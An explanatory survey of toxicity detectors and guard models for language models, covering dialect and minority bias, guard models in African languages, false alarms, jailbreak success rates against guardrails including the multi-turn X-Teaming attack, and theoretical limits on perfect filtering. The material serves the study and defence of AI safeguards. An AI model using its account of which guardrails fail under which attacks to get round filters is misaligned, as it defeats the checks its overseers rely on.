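Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Agreement among the raters was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They were unsure, for instance, how to treat sarcasm, quotations of toxic remarks, and rudeness about Nazis.

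Mentions of minority groups were especially common among the flagged texts. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the cleanest data, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. The figure for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations that mentioned "gay" and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Lowering the score further might mostly teach the system to avoid the word "gay".

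### Dialects and minority groups

Perspective also gives higher toxicity scores to African-American English. Among the tweets that Welbl and colleagues tested, 27.9% of those in African-American English scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in English typical of white Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for such differences. The people who label training data often don't know the dialect and mistake it for rudeness. Also, because many toxic comments attack minorities, detectors learn to associate the names of these groups with toxicity.

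A model made safer with such a detector can become worse at writing about these groups or in their dialects. Researchers usually measure this with the model's loss on existing text, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write such text. Perplexity, used earlier to measure fluency, is e raised to the power of the loss.

Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data raised the loss on every kind of text they tested. The loss rose more for African-American English than for white-aligned English, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The original model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors.

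Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with guided decoding on GPT-2. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 when they were in white-aligned English and by 4.3 when they mentioned minorities. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and GeDi increased that ratio to nearly 400 at the strongest setting tested. Crowdworkers who compared short continuations also found that every method, including output filtering, stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in African-American English, though there were only 50 prompts per dialect.

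Automatic scores can exaggerate differences between dialects too. When the language model was trained on the cleanest data, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters found similarly low toxicity for both groups.

### Why a filter's bias may not show up

The loss figures come mainly from models trained on filtered data, so they don't measure the effect of resampling. Xu and colleagues excluded output filtering from their perplexity comparison because it doesn't change the model's predictions, although it does change which texts reach the user.

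Welbl and colleagues estimated that test-time filtering, which kept the least toxic of four samples, raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token for each of six groups: male and female actors, and Asian, African, European and Hispanic Americans. These small, similar increases don't show that the detector is unbiased, because the researchers also prove that filtering can barely raise this measure, however biased the detector is.

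The proof covers a filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, so that it can't reject forever. If the base model writes text x with probability p(x), and the filter accepts it with probability c(x), the probability after filtering is

p(x)·c(x)/Z,

where Z is the average probability of acceptance over everything the model writes. Since c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, the new probability is at least ε·p(x). Taking −ln and dividing by the number of tokens n shows that the loss per token rises by at most

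−ln(ε)/n.

Suppose a detector wrongly classifies every biography of a female actor as toxic, and the filter lets only 1 in 100 of them through. If 30% of the base model's actor biographies were about women, only 0.4% of the released ones would be. But the loss on a 500-token biography would rise by at most 4.61/500, or about 0.009 per token, which is negligible beside a typical loss of 3.4. The rise is so small because the filter's penalty applies once per biography and is averaged over all 500 tokens.

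The bound is weaker for short texts. For a 25-token sentence in the same example, it is 0.18 per token. A better test for this kind of bias is to compare how often the filter rejects harmless texts about each group. Here, if the filter accepts all the biographies of men, it would reject 99% of those of women.

### Guard models in other languages

The dialect studies date from 2021 and used older detectors, so their figures may not apply to current guard models. More recent research has focused on languages rather than dialects, and shows that a detector that works well in English can be nearly useless in other languages.

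*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. A language model wrote safe and unsafe requests about the same local situations, and native speakers labelled them and checked the translations. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of 53.1% or less. About half of the requests were unsafe, so random guessing would score around 50%.

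Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful requests, while other guard models were more likely to flag harmless ones. In a resampling system, misses would let more harmful text through, and false alarms would waste tries and cause needless refusals. The test used requests rather than answers, so it doesn't measure either effect directly.

Suitable training data seems to matter more than a detector's size. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version did better than its 27-billion-parameter version, and the best open general-purpose model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%. Azime and colleagues also trained a detector with only 0.27 billion parameters that was competitive with the smaller ShieldGemma, though it had the advantage of learning from data produced in much the same way as the test.

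*UbuntuGuard* (2026), another test in African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English. It warns that English results overstate how well guard models work in languages with less training data.

Guard models that check answers can differ widely in how well they block harmful requests in Bengali. In a comparison of guardrails against jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues sent 315 such requests to Vicuna 13B, and 25.4% succeeded without a guardrail. Checking the answers with Llama Guard lowered this rate only slightly, to 24.8%, while WildGuard lowered it to 19.4% and GuardReasoner to 6.0%.

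English is not always the safest language, however. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, without separate detectors, and found that 22 configurations were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. The models' poor skills in those languages may partly explain this. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their answers were incoherent or incomplete, not because they refused. A test that counts any unhelpful answer as safe would overstate how safe these models are.

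### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Wang and colleagues also measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful. The worst guardrail, a version of SelfDefend that looks for harmful passages in the prompt, flagged 22.1% of them. On 805 ordinary instructions, no guardrail flagged more than 8.3%. A detector that rarely flags everyday requests may therefore still often flag legitimate questions about medicine, crime or weapons.

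Checking the answer as well as the prompt reduces false alarms. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts that sound harmful when it had only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also had the answer. For example, an answer about how to kill a Python process makes it clear that the user was asking about software.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, make the same case for models that process images. They point out that a model may respond to a risky request with a refusal or a warning, which doesn't need blocking. They trained a classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether the answer itself would be harmful, counting refusals and warnings as safe. They report that this method is about as safe as existing guardrails and causes far fewer needless refusals.

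A detector may judge mainly by the prompt even when it can see the model's answer, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did.

### Deliberate attacks

Most of the errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker searches for errors on purpose, so the error rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to the error rate under attack. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails against nine kinds of jailbreak on two base models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, first averaged over all nine kinds and then for X-Teaming, an automated attack that takes place over several messages.

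| Guardrail | Llama 3 8B, average | Vicuna 13B, average | Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming | Vicuna 13B, X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama Guard, checks answer | 22.5% | 50.3% | 96% | 97% |
| Prompt Guard, checks prompt | 16.3% | 34.3% | 91% | 98% |
| GradientCuff, uses model's gradients | 14.8% | 41.1% | 64% | 93% |
| WildGuard, checks answer | 15.8% | 22.5% | 95% | 93% |
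| GuardReasoner, checks answer | 14.1% | 19.2% | 95% | 90% |
| GuardReasoner, checks prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | 92% | 94% |

The averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. GuardReasoner's average when it checked prompts for Llama would have been under 4% without X-Teaming. Almost every guardrail was nearly useless against X-Teaming. GradientCuff was the main exception on Llama, but it lost this advantage on Vicuna, probably because it relies on the base model's own safety training.

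A well-trained base model can also make a weak detector look more effective than it is. Prompt Guard let through 59.7% of the attacks on Llama, but only 16.3% succeeded because Llama refused many of those that got through. Prompt Guard let through a similar share of the attacks on Vicuna, and 34.3% succeeded.

Despite its poor detection, Prompt Guard ranked first in a combined score for safety, speed, memory use and false alarms, because it's small and fast and rarely flags harmless prompts. Someone choosing a detector should therefore look at the score on each measure. Wang and colleagues conclude that no guardrail was best on every measure and that the right choice depends on the use.

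The study counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest of five harm scores, so it probably undercounted answers that were at least partly harmful. Both base models are also small and old. Constitutional Classifiers resisted human attackers much better, but only for a few kinds of weapons information.

### What theory rules out

Every detector tested so far makes errors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a much better detector can't always avoid them with a reasonable amount of computation. For any language model, there can be a second model whose answers are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the language model. The paper proves a similar limit for filters that check prompts and run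 much faster than the model they protect.

The main proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. Solving one of these puzzles takes at least a set amount of computation, done one step after another, so extra processors don't help. Cryptographers generally consider their existence plausible, but it is unproven.

The theorem shows only that such models can exist, and the researchers acknowledge that the models they constructed for the proof behave in a contrived way. The theorem also concerns harm that the filter can't recognise in the text. Ball and colleagues note that where harm is easy to recognise, building an output filter is trivial, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector of insults. It is more relevant to hidden flaws in computer code or plans with harmful consequences, which even an expert may miss. The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that use the base model's internal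 values, such as the probe in the later version of Constitutional Classifiers.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a detector with unlimited computation could be perfect, blocking every forbidden text and no permitted one. They assume that the model can produce any finite text. A perfect detector then exists only if the rule for what is forbidden is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and gives the right verdict, because the detector would itself be such an algorithm. If the rule is undecidable, every detector is wrong about infinitely many texts, because a programmer could make a detector with finitely many mistakes perfect by listing them as exceptions.

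An algorithm can always check a text for banned phrases, but none can decide for every possible program whether it would perform a harmful action. Any detector for such programs therefore makes infinitely many errors, though these can be extremely rare. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some detector blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that rate. Real chatbots also have a maximum answer length, so a perfect detector exists in principle for each of them, but there is no general procedure for finding it.

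A low average error rate also gives little protection against attackers. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, one in 10,000 is an attack, and 10% of the attacks succeed. The service would release 10 harmful answers a day even if its detector never made a mistake on ordinary requests.

Using more computation for filtering may not eliminate harmful output. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) reports experiments with several models and kinds of filter. The estimated rate of harmful output fell as filtering used more computation, but always levelled off above zero. Repeated checks by the same detector would likely produce this pattern, because they keep missing the same texts.

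Exact checks are still possible for narrow rules, like BloomScrub's limit on copied passages. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter checking answers for a fixed list of secret values leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. The filter wouldn't recognise a secret missing from the list.

Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions by an agent if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. Such a monitor could stop an agent from deleting any files, but it couldn't perfectly decide which emails are harmful to send, because that depends on their content.
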